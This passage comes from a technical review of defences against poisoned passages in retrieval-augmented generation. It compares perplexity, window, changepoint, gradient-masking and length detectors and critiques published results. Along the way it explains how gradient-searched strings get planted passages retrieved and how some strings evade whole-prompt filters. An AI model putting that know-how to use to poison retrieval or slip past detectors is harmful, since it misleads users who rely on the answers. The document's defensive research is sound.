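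A further test in the same study suggests that perplexity itself is not the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried a variant of RAGuard that scores the perplexity of the whole passage instead of its halves and keeps the similarity test. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, this variant flagged 13.3 per cent of clean passages. If it flags a passage whenever either test does, as RAGuard's rule implies, whole-passage perplexity alone flagged at most that share.

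The same variant's results on misses are less favourable. The similarity test alone missed 30.5 per cent of the poisoned passages, and adding whole-passage perplexity reduced that to 19.0 per cent, so perplexity failed to catch more than 60 per cent of the poisoned passages that had passed the similarity test.

All of these rates may be unreliable. The full version of RAGuard flags a passage if any of three tests does, and its false-positive rate on Natural Questions is 2.8 per cent. A version with only two of those tests has a rate of 40.0 per cent. An extra test can only add flags, so the full version's rate couldn't be lower if both versions used the same passages and thresholds. The runs must have differed in some way that the study doesn't describe.

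Cheng and colleagues define "detection accuracy" as the share of all passages, clean and poisoned, that the detector classified correctly. But their figures for the perplexity filter on Natural Questions are exactly one minus the miss rate, so they leave out false alarms.

#### The misses

The amount of prose could explain many of the missed PoisonedRAG passages. A typical passage has a perplexity close enough to a threshold of 200 that somewhat longer prose would bring it below that. Kim and colleagues used 30 searched tokens per passage. Cheng and colleagues don't report the length of either the prose or the searched tokens, so we can't tell from the two studies whether their passages contained more prose.

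This explanation fails for Phantom. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, each document contains 144 tokens found by search and one short command. With the same assumed surprises as before, such a document would have a perplexity of more than 4,000. A filter would miss a third of these documents only if its threshold were in the thousands, and almost no clean passage would exceed that. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that their filter missed 36.2 per cent of Phantom passages while flagging 15.9 per cent of clean ones.

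The simplest explanation would be that many of the passages Cheng and colleagues planted contained little or no nonsense. PoisonedRAG also has a black-box version, which needs no gradients and puts the question itself in front of the false prose. A filter would have trouble with such text, which could even have lower perplexity than Wikipedia, as prose written by a language model often has low perplexity. A lack of nonsense would also explain why four quite different attacks had broadly similar miss rates on Natural Questions, from 24.4 to 40.7 per cent. But Cheng and colleagues state that they focus on the white-box setting, so this is only a guess. Anyone with the planted texts and the threshold could settle the question by scoring the passages again with GPT-2.

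Until then, the removal rates reported by Kim and colleagues are the better guide to how often the filter catches strings of nonsense with a short piece of prose. They agree with the formula's prediction and with the earlier tests. The 69.7 per cent figure is not a usable estimate of the false alarm rate. The 19.7 per cent that Cheng and colleagues measured without an attack is more credible, but they used a threshold that nobody else can reproduce.

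Zou and colleagues considered perplexity as a defence when they introduced PoisonedRAG. Kim and colleagues cite them for the warning that filters based on perplexity or vector length can also remove legitimate, relevant documents. The original work is therefore closer to Cheng and colleagues on false alarms, but the warning doesn't support a rate near 70 per cent.

Detection in general did worse in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, where the defences that try to identify poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most of the attacks. This result is only loosely relevant to nonsense text generated with gradients, because seven of the 13 attacks assume no access to the retriever's parameters and so can't use its gradients.

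All of these comparisons use collections of fairly short passages. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MIRAGE* that collections such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA don't resemble the long, dense documents in many working systems. In a longer passage, more prose surrounds a string of fixed size, which makes it harder to detect by whole-passage perplexity. But an average over more tokens also varies less among clean passages, so a defender can set a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms. In the example above, a string followed by 200 tokens of prose scored 44, against 20 for the prose alone, so a filter could catch it without many false alarms only if nearly all clean passages of that length scored below 44.

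## Finding the odd stretch inside a passage

The longer the passage, the less an adversarial string raises its overall perplexity. Adding a 20-token string at 9 nats per token to a clean passage with a perplexity of 20 raises the perplexity to 55 if the passage has 100 tokens, but only to 25 if it has 500. Plenty of harmless text scores above 25. The string alone has a perplexity of about 8,100 in either passage.

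Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, give GPT-2 perplexities for such mixed documents. They picked random documents unrelated to a question and added HotFlip tokens so that a retriever would return them for that question. In one version the tokens formed a block, and in the other the search scattered them through the document.

| Retriever attacked | Natural Questions, block | Natural Questions, scattered | FiQA, block | FiQA, scattered |
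|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 989 | 1,827 | 274 | 631 |
| ANCE | 5,726 | 12,021 | 466 | 1,095 |
| Multilingual E5 | 113 | 392 | 86 | 252 |
| GTE Large | 224 | 447 | 113 | 303 |
| No added tokens | 143 | 143 | 143 | 143 |

Scattered odd tokens scored higher than a block of them in all eight comparisons, which fits the idea that each odd token also disrupts the text around it. Every figure for poisoned passages is lower on FiQA than on Natural Questions, probably partly because FiQA's documents are longer on average and dilute the odd tokens.

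Three of the blocks scored below the clean text. Dilution can't explain this, because adding tokens more surprising than the rest raises the average. The clean figure of 143 is the same for both collections, which would be an unlikely coincidence for encyclopedia articles and finance posts, so it may be wrong for one of them. The strings may also have been only mildly odd. Pathmanathan and colleagues kept the searches short to save computing time, and in a smaller follow-up, strings from equally short searches against E5 succeeded only 16 per cent of the time.

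### Scoring short windows

The simplest remedy is to average over short stretches of the passage and flag it if any stretch scores too high. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (September 2023) on jailbreak prompts, which are requests for harmful help written to get past a chat model's refusals. Each prompt ended in a 20-token suffix found by GCG, a gradient-based search aimed at chat models.

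"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" tests a filter that cuts the prompt into consecutive windows of ten tokens and computes the average surprise in each. The threshold is the highest window score in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests without suffixes, so none of those requests sets off the filter. In tests with five chat models of six or seven billion parameters, the filter caught every prompt with an adversarial suffix.

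However, the whole-prompt filter did almost as well, letting through at most 1 per cent. The requests were short, so there was little prose to dilute the suffix. The test therefore shows that windows catch GCG strings, but it couldn't show much advantage over scoring the whole text. The filters differed more when the attacker designed strings to evade them. Those strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one.

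The ten-token window suits a 20-token suffix. If windows of *w* tokens don't overlap, a string is guaranteed to fill one completely only if it is at least 2*w* − 1 tokens long, which is 19 tokens here. A defender can also slide the window along one token at a time, so that any string of ten tokens fills one. This adds almost no computation, because the scoring model processes the passage once and every window score is an average of the same token surprises.

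Scoring windows instead of whole passages causes more false alarms. An average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a hundred, so one unusual name or formula can make a window of a clean passage look like nonsense. Longer passages have more windows and so more chances of a false alarm. If one clean window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, the filter flags 1.0 per cent of 100-token passages but 4.9 per cent of 500-token ones. In the test by Jain and colleagues, the windowed filter flagged about 9 per cent of ordinary instructions, against 6 per cent for the whole-prompt filter. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold from the highest window score of each passage in a clean sample, separately for short and long passages.

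Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score found in clean text. This is risky in a large collection, because one clean list of chemical names could push the threshold above the scores of most adversarial strings. Using a percentile of the clean scores avoids this but produces a known share of false alarms.

Cheng and colleagues ran a windowed filter on retrieved passages. It missed fewer poisoned passages than their whole-passage filter in every combination of four attacks and five collections. But against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it still missed 29.2 per cent of poisoned passages and flagged 20.4 per cent of clean ones. If the poisoned passages began with a string of about 30 tokens, as in the test by Kim and colleagues, nearly every one should contain a window of pure nonsense. As with the study's whole-passage figures, either the threshold was unusual or many of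 the passages contained less nonsense than expected. Cheng and colleagues do not report the window length or the threshold.

### Comparing two halves

RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues' own defence, uses only two windows. It splits each passage near the middle or at a punctuation mark and computes the average surprise of each half, $f_1$ and $f_2$. It then calculates

$$\mathrm{PD} = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \mathrm{PM} = \max(f_1, f_2)$$

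where PD stands for "perplexity difference" and PM for "perplexity maximum". The examples below again assume 9 nats per token for a string and 3 for prose.

| Passage | First half | Second half | PD | PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens of prose | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 30-token string, then 40 tokens of prose | 8.14 | 3.00 | 5.14 | 8.14 |
| 70 tokens of string | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
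| 30-token string, then 200 tokens of prose | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 | 4.57 |

Cheng and colleagues added PM because a passage made entirely of nonsense has a PD of zero, the same as clean prose. The last row shows that a long passage still dilutes the string, because splitting the passage in two can at most double the string's share of the tokens. A ten-token window inside the string would still score 9.

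RAGuard flags a retrieved passage if its PD falls in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of values for the 1,000 sampled passages, or if its PM falls in the highest 2.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues describe 2.5 per cent as the upper limit on false alarms, but the PD test alone flags 5 per cent of the sample because it has two tails. With no attack, RAGuard flagged 4.3 per cent of retrieved clean passages on Natural Questions, 2.5 per cent on MS MARCO and 6.3 per cent on HotpotQA. These rates may differ from the nominal ones because retrieved passages aren't a random sample.

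A third test flags passages that match the question unusually well, since an attacker needs a high match to get a passage retrieved. The threshold is the 97.5th percentile of the similarity scores in the random sample. Taken literally, this rule would flag nearly everything, because the retriever has picked the best matches out of 2.7 million passages, and even clean results should match the question better than almost any random passage. Yet the test alone flagged only 4.7 per cent of clean passages on Natural Questions. Cheng and colleagues presumably set the threshold differently, perhaps from the match between clean passages and the questions they answer, so anyone who rebuilds RAGuard will have to decide how to set it.

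RAGuard also retrieves 15 candidate passages instead of five. It removes every passage that fails any of the three tests and gives the answering model the best five that remain, so clean passages can replace the poisoned ones. The main experiment used five poisoned passages per question. With more than seven, the share of correct answers began to fall, because most questions had at most five relevant clean passages in the collection.

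The error rates against PoisonedRAG were much lower than with windows.

| Collection | Windows, missed | Windows, clean flagged | RAGuard, missed | RAGuard, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2% | 20.4% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 19.3% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| MS MARCO | 28.5% | 19.7% | 7.6% | 3.9% |

The comparison mixes two changes, because RAGuard has the similarity test and the windowed filter doesn't. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of splitting the passage by combining the similarity test with either the surprise of the whole passage or that of its more surprising half (the PM score).

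| Collection | Whole passage, missed | Whole passage, clean flagged | Worse half, missed | Worse half, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.0% | 13.3% | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| HotpotQA | 26.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| MS MARCO | 42.4% | 13.5% | 8.0% | 17.4% |

On all three collections, splitting the passages reduced missed detections by more than two thirds at a similar false-positive rate. This is the study's best evidence that local scoring helps, and it agrees with the expectation that averaging over a whole passage dilutes a short suffix's effect on the score.

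The exact miss rates are less reliable. On MS MARCO, the PD and PM tests together caught 65.0 per cent of the poisoned passages, and the similarity test alone caught 20.2 per cent. Even if these catches did not overlap, all three tests together could catch at most 85.2 per cent. RAGuard would therefore miss at least 14.8 per cent, but the reported figure is 7.6 per cent. The study's false-positive rates contain the same kind of contradiction.

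#### The guarantee

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let *p* be the probability that a text given to the answering model is poisoned and has survived all three tests, and suppose that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its *k* texts are clean. If *p* is below one half, they state, the share of correct answers is at least $1 - e^{-ck}$, with

$$c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)^2 p$$

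This constant shrinks to zero as *p* does, so the guarantee would become weaker as the poison disappeared. The error is in the last step of the proof. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits how often a count of independent events can rise far above its average. Here the average count is *kp*, and the count has to reach *k*/2, which is higher by a factor of 1 + δ. Substituting these values gives

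$$\delta = \frac{k/2 - kp}{kp}, \qquad \frac{\delta^2 kp}{3} = k\,\frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)^2}{3p}$$

so *p* belongs in the denominator. This form of the bound also requires δ to be at most 1, which means that *p* must be at least one quarter. A standard form that works for every *p* below one half gives

$$c = \frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)^2}{\tfrac{1}{2} + p}$$

With *p* = 0.25 and five texts, the published constant guarantees that at least 2.6 per cent of answers are correct, while the corrected constant guarantees at least 34 per cent. The published inequality holds under its assumptions, but it is too weak to be of much use.

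Even with the constant corrected, the calculation rests on faulty assumptions. Cheng and colleagues calculate *p* from the share of poison in the whole collection, but attackers build poisoned passages to be retrieved. The 500 in this experiment make up less than 0.02 per cent of Natural Questions, yet five of them can fill a third of the 15 candidates for a question. The calculation also multiplies the miss rates of the three tests, which is valid only if their errors are independent. PD and PM are calculated from the same two numbers, so their errors can't be independent. Even if these two are treated as one test, multiplying predicts a miss rate of 3.3 per cent on Natural Questions, close to the reported 3.8, but 27.9 per cent on MS MARCO, where the reported rate is 7.6.

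### Adding up small deviations

Windows and halves have fixed edges, which may split the adversarial string. A running total avoids this by starting wherever the text begins to look odd. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies this idea, called changepoint detection, to prompts with adversarial suffixes.

They track entropy instead of surprise. Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability *p*(*v*), and the entropy of this distribution is

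$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v) \ln p(v)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is before the token appears. If 20 tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A strange token does not affect the entropy at its own position, but it usually makes the following positions harder to predict.

The detector needs to know what entropy is normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues take it from the system prompt, the fixed instruction that a chat model receives before each user's message. They compute the median entropy over its tokens and a measure of the usual distance from that median. Each later entropy becomes a standardised value $Z_t$, which is zero at the median and 1 at one usual distance above it. The running sum is then

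$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - s), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

where *s* is an optional slack that makes the detector ignore small rises. The main tests set it to zero. The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold *h*, and it estimates that the string began just after the last time the sum was zero.

In this invented run, the threshold is 4 and a string starts at the fifth token.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
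|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| $W_t$ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

No single value is extreme, but the sum passes the threshold at the ninth token. The sum was last zero at the fourth token, so the detector correctly places the start of the string at the fifth. A single value of 3.5 in ordinary text would raise the sum to 3.5, but the next few values below the median would lower it again without an alarm.

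For their main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five kinds of attack, several of which favour readable text. They chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more readable attacks. This matching ensured that whole-prompt perplexity would separate the two sets poorly, with an AUC close to 0.5. For the windowed filter, they tried five window lengths and reported the one that worked best with each model.

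| Model | AUC, whole prompt | AUC, best window | AUC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The running sum's advantage over windows is large for the two LLaMA models and small or absent for the two Vicuna models and the smaller Qwen. The running sum also doesn't require a defender to choose a window length. The best length varied from one token to 15, and a defender wouldn't know it in advance.

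The running sum also located the string better. With LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6 per cent of the prompts it flagged set off an alarm inside the suffix and not before it, compared with 17 to 46 per cent for windows. The other 20.4 per cent were harmless prompts, so every alarm on an adversarial prompt fell inside the suffix. A defender could use this to delete the odd stretch or show it to a reviewer. But these figures come from a lenient threshold. Combined with the other published results, they imply that the detector flagged about a fifth of the harmless prompts, although Alshaalan and Rodrigues had chosen those prompts to be difficult.

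Most of the gain comes from the running sum rather than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with ordinary surprise on LLaMA-2-7B, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.92. They kept entropy because it let them take the baseline from the system prompt. A defender with a collection of passages can take the baseline from a clean sample instead, so a running sum of GPT-2 surprises looks like the better starting point. A filter that computes perplexity already calculates those surprises.

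The results may not carry over to retrieved passages, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave to future work. They also leave to future work strings at the start of a text, which is where PoisonedRAG puts its string. The sum should still rise there, since it compares each token with an outside baseline and not with the text before it. However, the opening tokens of clean passages also tend to be surprising, so the threshold would have to allow for that.

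Without slack, a single threshold would wrongly flag long passages more often than short ones. The sum on clean text wanders at random, and its typical peak grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a clean 400-token passage would peak about twice as high as a 100-token one. A positive slack pulls the sum back towards zero but also makes mildly unusual strings harder to catch.

The running sum can also select inputs for a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to choose which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier. In one set-up, this cut the calls to LLaMA Guard by 42 per cent without worsening the overall result. A retrieval system could do the same with passages, running the slower check only on those with a high sum.

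### Testing the tokens behind the match

Apart from RAGuard's similarity test, the methods described so far do not use the question. Gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP), the method of Kim and colleagues, uses it to find which part of the passage to check. If a string got the passage retrieved, the tokens that contribute most to the match with the question should be in that string.

For each token in a retrieved passage, GMTP computes how strongly a small change to that token's vector would change the retrieval score:

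$$g_t = \left\| \nabla_{e_t} \, \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)) \right\|$$

Here $e_t$ is the retriever's input vector for token *t*, and the double bars give the size of the gradient. An attacker uses the same kind of information to choose swaps. GMTP keeps the tokens whose gradients are larger than the passage's average, up to ten.

GMTP then hides these tokens and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, to estimate the probability of the original token in each position. Some of the ten may be ordinary words, so GMTP averages only the five lowest probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this average the P-score, and a low value is suspicious.

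The threshold is one tenth of the average P-score for 1,000 relevant clean passages, each paired with its question. With DPR as the retriever, that average was 0.225 on Natural Questions, so the threshold was 0.0225. These invented cases show how the rule works:

| Passage | Five lowest probabilities | P-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.21 | No |
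| Passage with a string | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0008 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Clean passage full of rare names | 0.001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.017 | Yes |

Adding more prose doesn't dilute this score, because GMTP examines at most ten tokens however long the passage is. In the PoisonedRAG test on Natural Questions, about 86 per cent of the tokens GMTP picked came from the search. The average P-score was 0.0002 for poisoned passages and 0.29 for relevant clean ones, and the threshold was far from both.

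On all three collections, GMTP removed at least 99.9 per cent of retrieved PoisonedRAG passages with DPR and at least 98.7 per cent with Contriever. It removed every Phantom passage, although that result again rests on only five documents. With ColBERT, a retriever that compares the question and the passage token by token, it removed 95.7 per cent of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions. With DPR on Natural Questions, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer fell from 80.0 to 3.5 per cent. GMTP removed passages less reliably when the search had changed only a few tokens.

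A defender may have no list of questions matched with relevant passages, so Kim and colleagues also set the threshold using the average P-score from random passages. On Natural Questions with DPR this lowered the threshold by two thirds, but GMTP still removed at least 98 per cent of the poisoned passages in every test.

#### What GMTP does to clean results

Removing clean passages is a bigger problem. The table gives retrieval quality (nDCG@10, from 0 to 1) on the collections with no attack. For the last column, Kim and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model trained differently.

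| Collection | Contriever, no filter | Contriever, GMTP | DPR, no filter | DPR, GMTP | DPR, GMTP with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.452 | 0.418 | 0.389 | 0.385 |
| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.519 | 0.261 | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.386 | 0.171 | 0.114 | 0.152 |

The DPR figures come from tests of Phantom and of an attack that favours natural-sounding text. Both tests added the word "iPhone" to the questions. On MS MARCO, the drop from 0.171 to 0.114 is one third, and the drop with Contriever was one quarter.

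In the PoisonedRAG test with DPR, the apparent rise in quality on clean Natural Questions under GMTP, from 0.418 to 0.478, is probably an artefact. DPR's unfiltered score is 0.418 with or without "iPhone" in the questions, whereas adding the word lowered Contriever's from 0.488 to 0.444. Kim and colleagues may have used one unfiltered DPR figure for both sets of questions. The table above leaves out that comparison, and the remaining losses are similar for the two retrievers.

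These losses can occur despite the low reported false-positive rate, which was 3.9 to 5.1 per cent without an attack. The rate covers all ten retrieved passages, but MS MARCO usually marks only one as relevant to a question. Removing that passage for a third of the questions would add only about three percentage points to the rate.

Relevant passages may be especially likely to be removed by mistake because of how GMTP chooses its tokens. A passage often matches a question through a rare name or technical term, which is hard to predict once hidden. Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important tokens with low probabilities, so they average five probabilities instead of using the lowest one. Switching the model to RoBERTa cut the loss on MS MARCO from a third to about a ninth, while GMTP still removed at least 99.9 per cent of the poisoned passages.

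GMTP has no clear advantage over whole-passage perplexity for detecting strings of obvious nonsense in short passages. Whole-passage perplexity caught nearly all of them in the same study, with little harm to clean retrieval. GMTP did much better when the attack favoured natural-sounding text. It should also do better in long passages, where the surrounding text dilutes the suffix's effect on whole-passage perplexity, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that separately.

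GMTP needs the retriever's gradients, which a service that rents its retriever from another company may not have. It also has to run again for each question, because a different question may match different tokens. The delay is moderate, and Kim and colleagues measured it at about 20 per cent less than the delay from perplexity filtering.

### Masking segments and watching the score

RAGMask, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, also looks for the part of a passage that makes it match the query, but it uses no language model and doesn't test whether the text makes sense. It retrieves more passages than it needs and divides each one into short segments. It masks one segment at a time, encodes the passage again and compares the new retrieval score with the original. If the score falls by at least a set margin, RAGMask removes that segment. It then scores the cleaned passages again and keeps the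 highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a passage scores 1.60 and the margin is 0.30. Masking a segment of ordinary prose lowers the score to 1.55, so the segment stays. Masking the segment that contains the string lowers the score to 0.90, so RAGMask deletes that segment. Without the string, the passage should rank lower.

RAGMask avoids GMTP's difficulty with rare names, since a word can be improbable without contributing much to the score. But a clean passage's match may depend on the one sentence that answers the question, and RAGMask deletes that sentence if the margin is too small. Pathmanathan and colleagues still report that RAGMask reduced the quality of clean retrieval only a little, and less than RAGPart, their other defence, which averages the vectors of separately encoded fragments. RAGPart reduced attack success slightly more, but both methods worked across four kinds of attack on Natural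 Questions and FiQA.

RAGMask also requires a lot of computation. With 20 candidates of 200 tokens, each split into ten-token segments, the retriever must encode 400 masked passages for every question. GMTP would need at most 200 BERT predictions for the same candidates, plus one gradient calculation per candidate. The retriever can process the masked passages in parallel, and Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that RAGMask still requires less computation than defences that run the answering model several times.

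The experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues favours RAGMask because the planted documents had nothing to do with the questions, so removing the added tokens left nothing that the retriever would rank highly. The false prose in a PoisonedRAG passage is on the right subject, and Zou and colleagues found that it often succeeds without added tokens. RAGMask could delete the tokens from such a passage and still give the false claim to the answering model, whereas GMTP discards the whole passage once it finds them. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences may fail when the retriever would return the false document anyway.

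## Length as a warning sign

Every token of an adversarial string makes the passage longer and tells the reader nothing, so length seems worth checking. But "too long" can mean several things:

- The passage is longer than others in the collection.
- The passage is longer than its message requires.
- The passage contains a long run of tokens that adds no information.

A passage can contain a jumble of words without being unusually long. The invented passage about the Marlow Street pool has only 25 words, while passages in Natural Questions average 79. Its first ten words are a jumble, and the remaining 15 are its message.

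A program can compare a passage's length with the rest of the collection by counting tokens, but it can't tell how many words the message needs without first deciding what the message is. A language model could write a shorter version for comparison, though most clean passages would shrink too. For example, someone asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours needs one sentence, and the pool's page probably also covers prices, lockers and parking.

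Programs can only indirectly detect a run of tokens that adds no information, and perplexity catches only one kind. A nonsense string has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. Repetition also adds no information, but it is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score prompts that ended in 20 exclamation marks, and all of them had a perplexity below 18. A defender who also wants to catch repetition needs another test, such as how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

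### How long a string has to be

A length check would be most useful if short adversarial strings didn't work. Zhong and colleagues tested whether they do by attacking Contriever-ms with fifty planted passages of different lengths, each made entirely by search.

| Tokens per passage | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Natural Questions | 63.5% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 79.2% |

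Lengthening the passage beyond 20 tokens didn't help. Contriever-ms averages the vectors of all the tokens in a passage into one, and 20 tokens are apparently enough to move that average about as far as the search can move it. The slight decline after that may come from the search itself. If Zhong and colleagues used their usual 5,000 steps for every length, each position got about 250 attempts at a better token in a 20-token passage but only 50 in a 100-token passage.

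The exact success rates are uncertain, because Li and colleagues later reran the test with 50-token passages and got 96.0 per cent instead of 80.9. They didn't repeat it at other lengths. Still, the 63.5 per cent success rate with ten tokens shows that a short string can work.

Length mattered more with ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token.

| Planted passages | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
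| Attack success with 50 tokens each | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Attack success with 250 tokens each | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to ColBERT's use of many vectors, which makes its score less sensitive to any single token. The scoring formula suggests a more specific reason:

$$S(Q, T) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot t_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the vector of the *i*-th token in the question and $t_j$ is that of the *j*-th token in the passage. ColBERT finds the best match in the passage for each question token and adds up these matches. A passage that has to match many different questions needs good matches for many different tokens, and 250 tokens have room for more of them than 50. Poor matches don't lower the score, because the formula uses only the best match for each question token. When a single averaged vector represents the passage, every token affects that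 average.

Even 250 tokens may not look unusually long. That is about 190 words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token, and about one in twenty Natural Questions passages is longer.

### Measured lengths of clean and poisoned passages

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) compares the word counts of passages inserted by PoisonedRAG's released code with those of clean passages. The table gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

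| Collection | Clean passages, words | Poisoned passages, words |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8 / 81 / 195 | 31 / 36 / 41 |
| HotpotQA | 10 / 79 / 182 | 34 / 42 / 57 |
| MS MARCO | 26 / 52 / 105 | 28 / 32 / 37 |

The typical poisoned passage is about half as long as the typical clean one, so a rule that flags unusually long passages would catch almost no poisoned ones.

These passages come from the black-box version of the attack, which uses no token search. A white-box passage with the 30-token string that Kim and colleagues used would have about 50 words, still below the median for clean passages in Natural Questions. A Phantom document, with 144 searched tokens, would have around 110 words. That length is ordinary for Natural Questions but would put the document among the longest 5 per cent of passages in MS MARCO. Both word counts are rough estimates because searched strings contain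 many word fragments.

Kumar and Sahaym also tested a detector that uses only length. It flags short passages as suspicious, whereas the usual worry is that adversarial strings are long. They ran it on four collections, using PoisonedRAG's own text for Natural Questions and template-generated passages for the other three.

| Collection | AUC | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.81 | 100% |
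| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0% |
| Financial reports | 0.10 | 100% |
| Legal contracts | Not stated | 18.3% |

The detector scored perfectly on medical abstracts because the poisoned passages there had about 37 to 50 words, and almost every clean abstract was longer. In the financial collection, the poisoned passages tended to be longer than the clean ones, so the detector ranked them as less suspicious. Treating longer passages as more suspicious would raise the AUC there to 0.90 but lower it to zero on the medical abstracts. A defender therefore needs to know both the collection and the attack to decide whether short or long passages are suspicious.

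On Natural Questions, the detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught no poisoned passages at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The AUC is good because most clean passages are longer than the poisoned ones. But the shortest 5 per cent of clean passages have eight words or fewer, so a threshold that flags only those clean passages misses a poisoned passage of 36 words.

The tests used only 40 questions per collection, and none of the poisoned passages came from a gradient search. No published study appears to have tested length alone on passages that did. Judging by the word counts, length alone would probably work poorly, at least where clean passages vary in length as much as they do in Natural Questions.

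### What chunking does to a length check

Cutting documents into chunks of a fixed size makes clean passages nearly uniform in length. Kumar and Sahaym's legal collection consists of contracts cut into 150-word chunks, so almost any passage of another length stands out. The poisoned passages in that collection ranged from about 41 to 183 words. A detector that flags only short passages would miss those longer than 150 words, which may account for the 18.3 per cent.

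Length probably looks like a strong signal because of how researchers build their tests. They often cut the clean documents into passages, then insert the poisoned passages whole. In the published test of D-SCAN, a detector that examines the answering model's attention, every clean passage had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162. Kumar and Sahaym found that word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999 on those passages. A high score on that test may therefore show only that a detector has picked up on length.

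In a working system, the same program splits every document, including planted ones, into chunks. A long planted document becomes chunks of the standard size. A short one becomes a single short chunk, but so does every short clean page, and most documents end with a short chunk. Chunk length is therefore almost no evidence of who wrote the text. A defender could measure documents before splitting them, but an attacker can make a document any length.

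Retriever settings can create the same problem in a test. In the main experiment of *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), the retriever encoded up to 128 tokens of each clean passage but up to 512 of each poisoned one. This could have made the poisoned passages easier to detect, by their length or by the length of their vectors. The study therefore includes two control experiments on HotpotQA, a check that few studies of poisoned passages make. One used a limit of 512 tokens for every passage, and the other also scaled all vectors to length one. Both used newly set detector thresholds, and the main differences between planting one passage and planting five remained.

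Chunking also affects the attack. Suppose someone hides a 70-token passage, made up of a string followed by a false claim, at a random point in a long document. If a program cuts the document into chunks of 200 tokens without overlap, the chance that a cut falls inside the passage is 69 in 200, or about 35 per cent. The cut may leave the string in one chunk and much of the claim in the next, so that the chunk the retriever returns no longer misleads anyone. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap, which makes it more likely that one chunk contains the whole passage.

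Smaller chunks also make whole-passage perplexity more useful, because they contain less ordinary prose to offset an adversarial string's high perplexity. A defender would rarely choose a chunk size for that reason alone, though.

### Using length together with perplexity

Length is more informative when a detector combines it with perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas showed this in August 2023 with jailbreak prompts, not retrieved passages. They used GCG to make 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests and added 79 human-written jailbreaks. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including questions about Wikipedia passages, programming tasks and messages from real conversations with GPT-4.

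Many ordinary prompts had very high perplexity, some ten times that of the adversarial ones. These were mostly very short, such as a single word or phrase that made sense only as part of a conversation. For some one-word prompts, such as "Continue", perplexity could not be calculated. The adversarial prompts were longer because each consisted of a complete request and a 20-token suffix. High perplexity therefore usually indicated an attack in longer prompts but not in very short ones.

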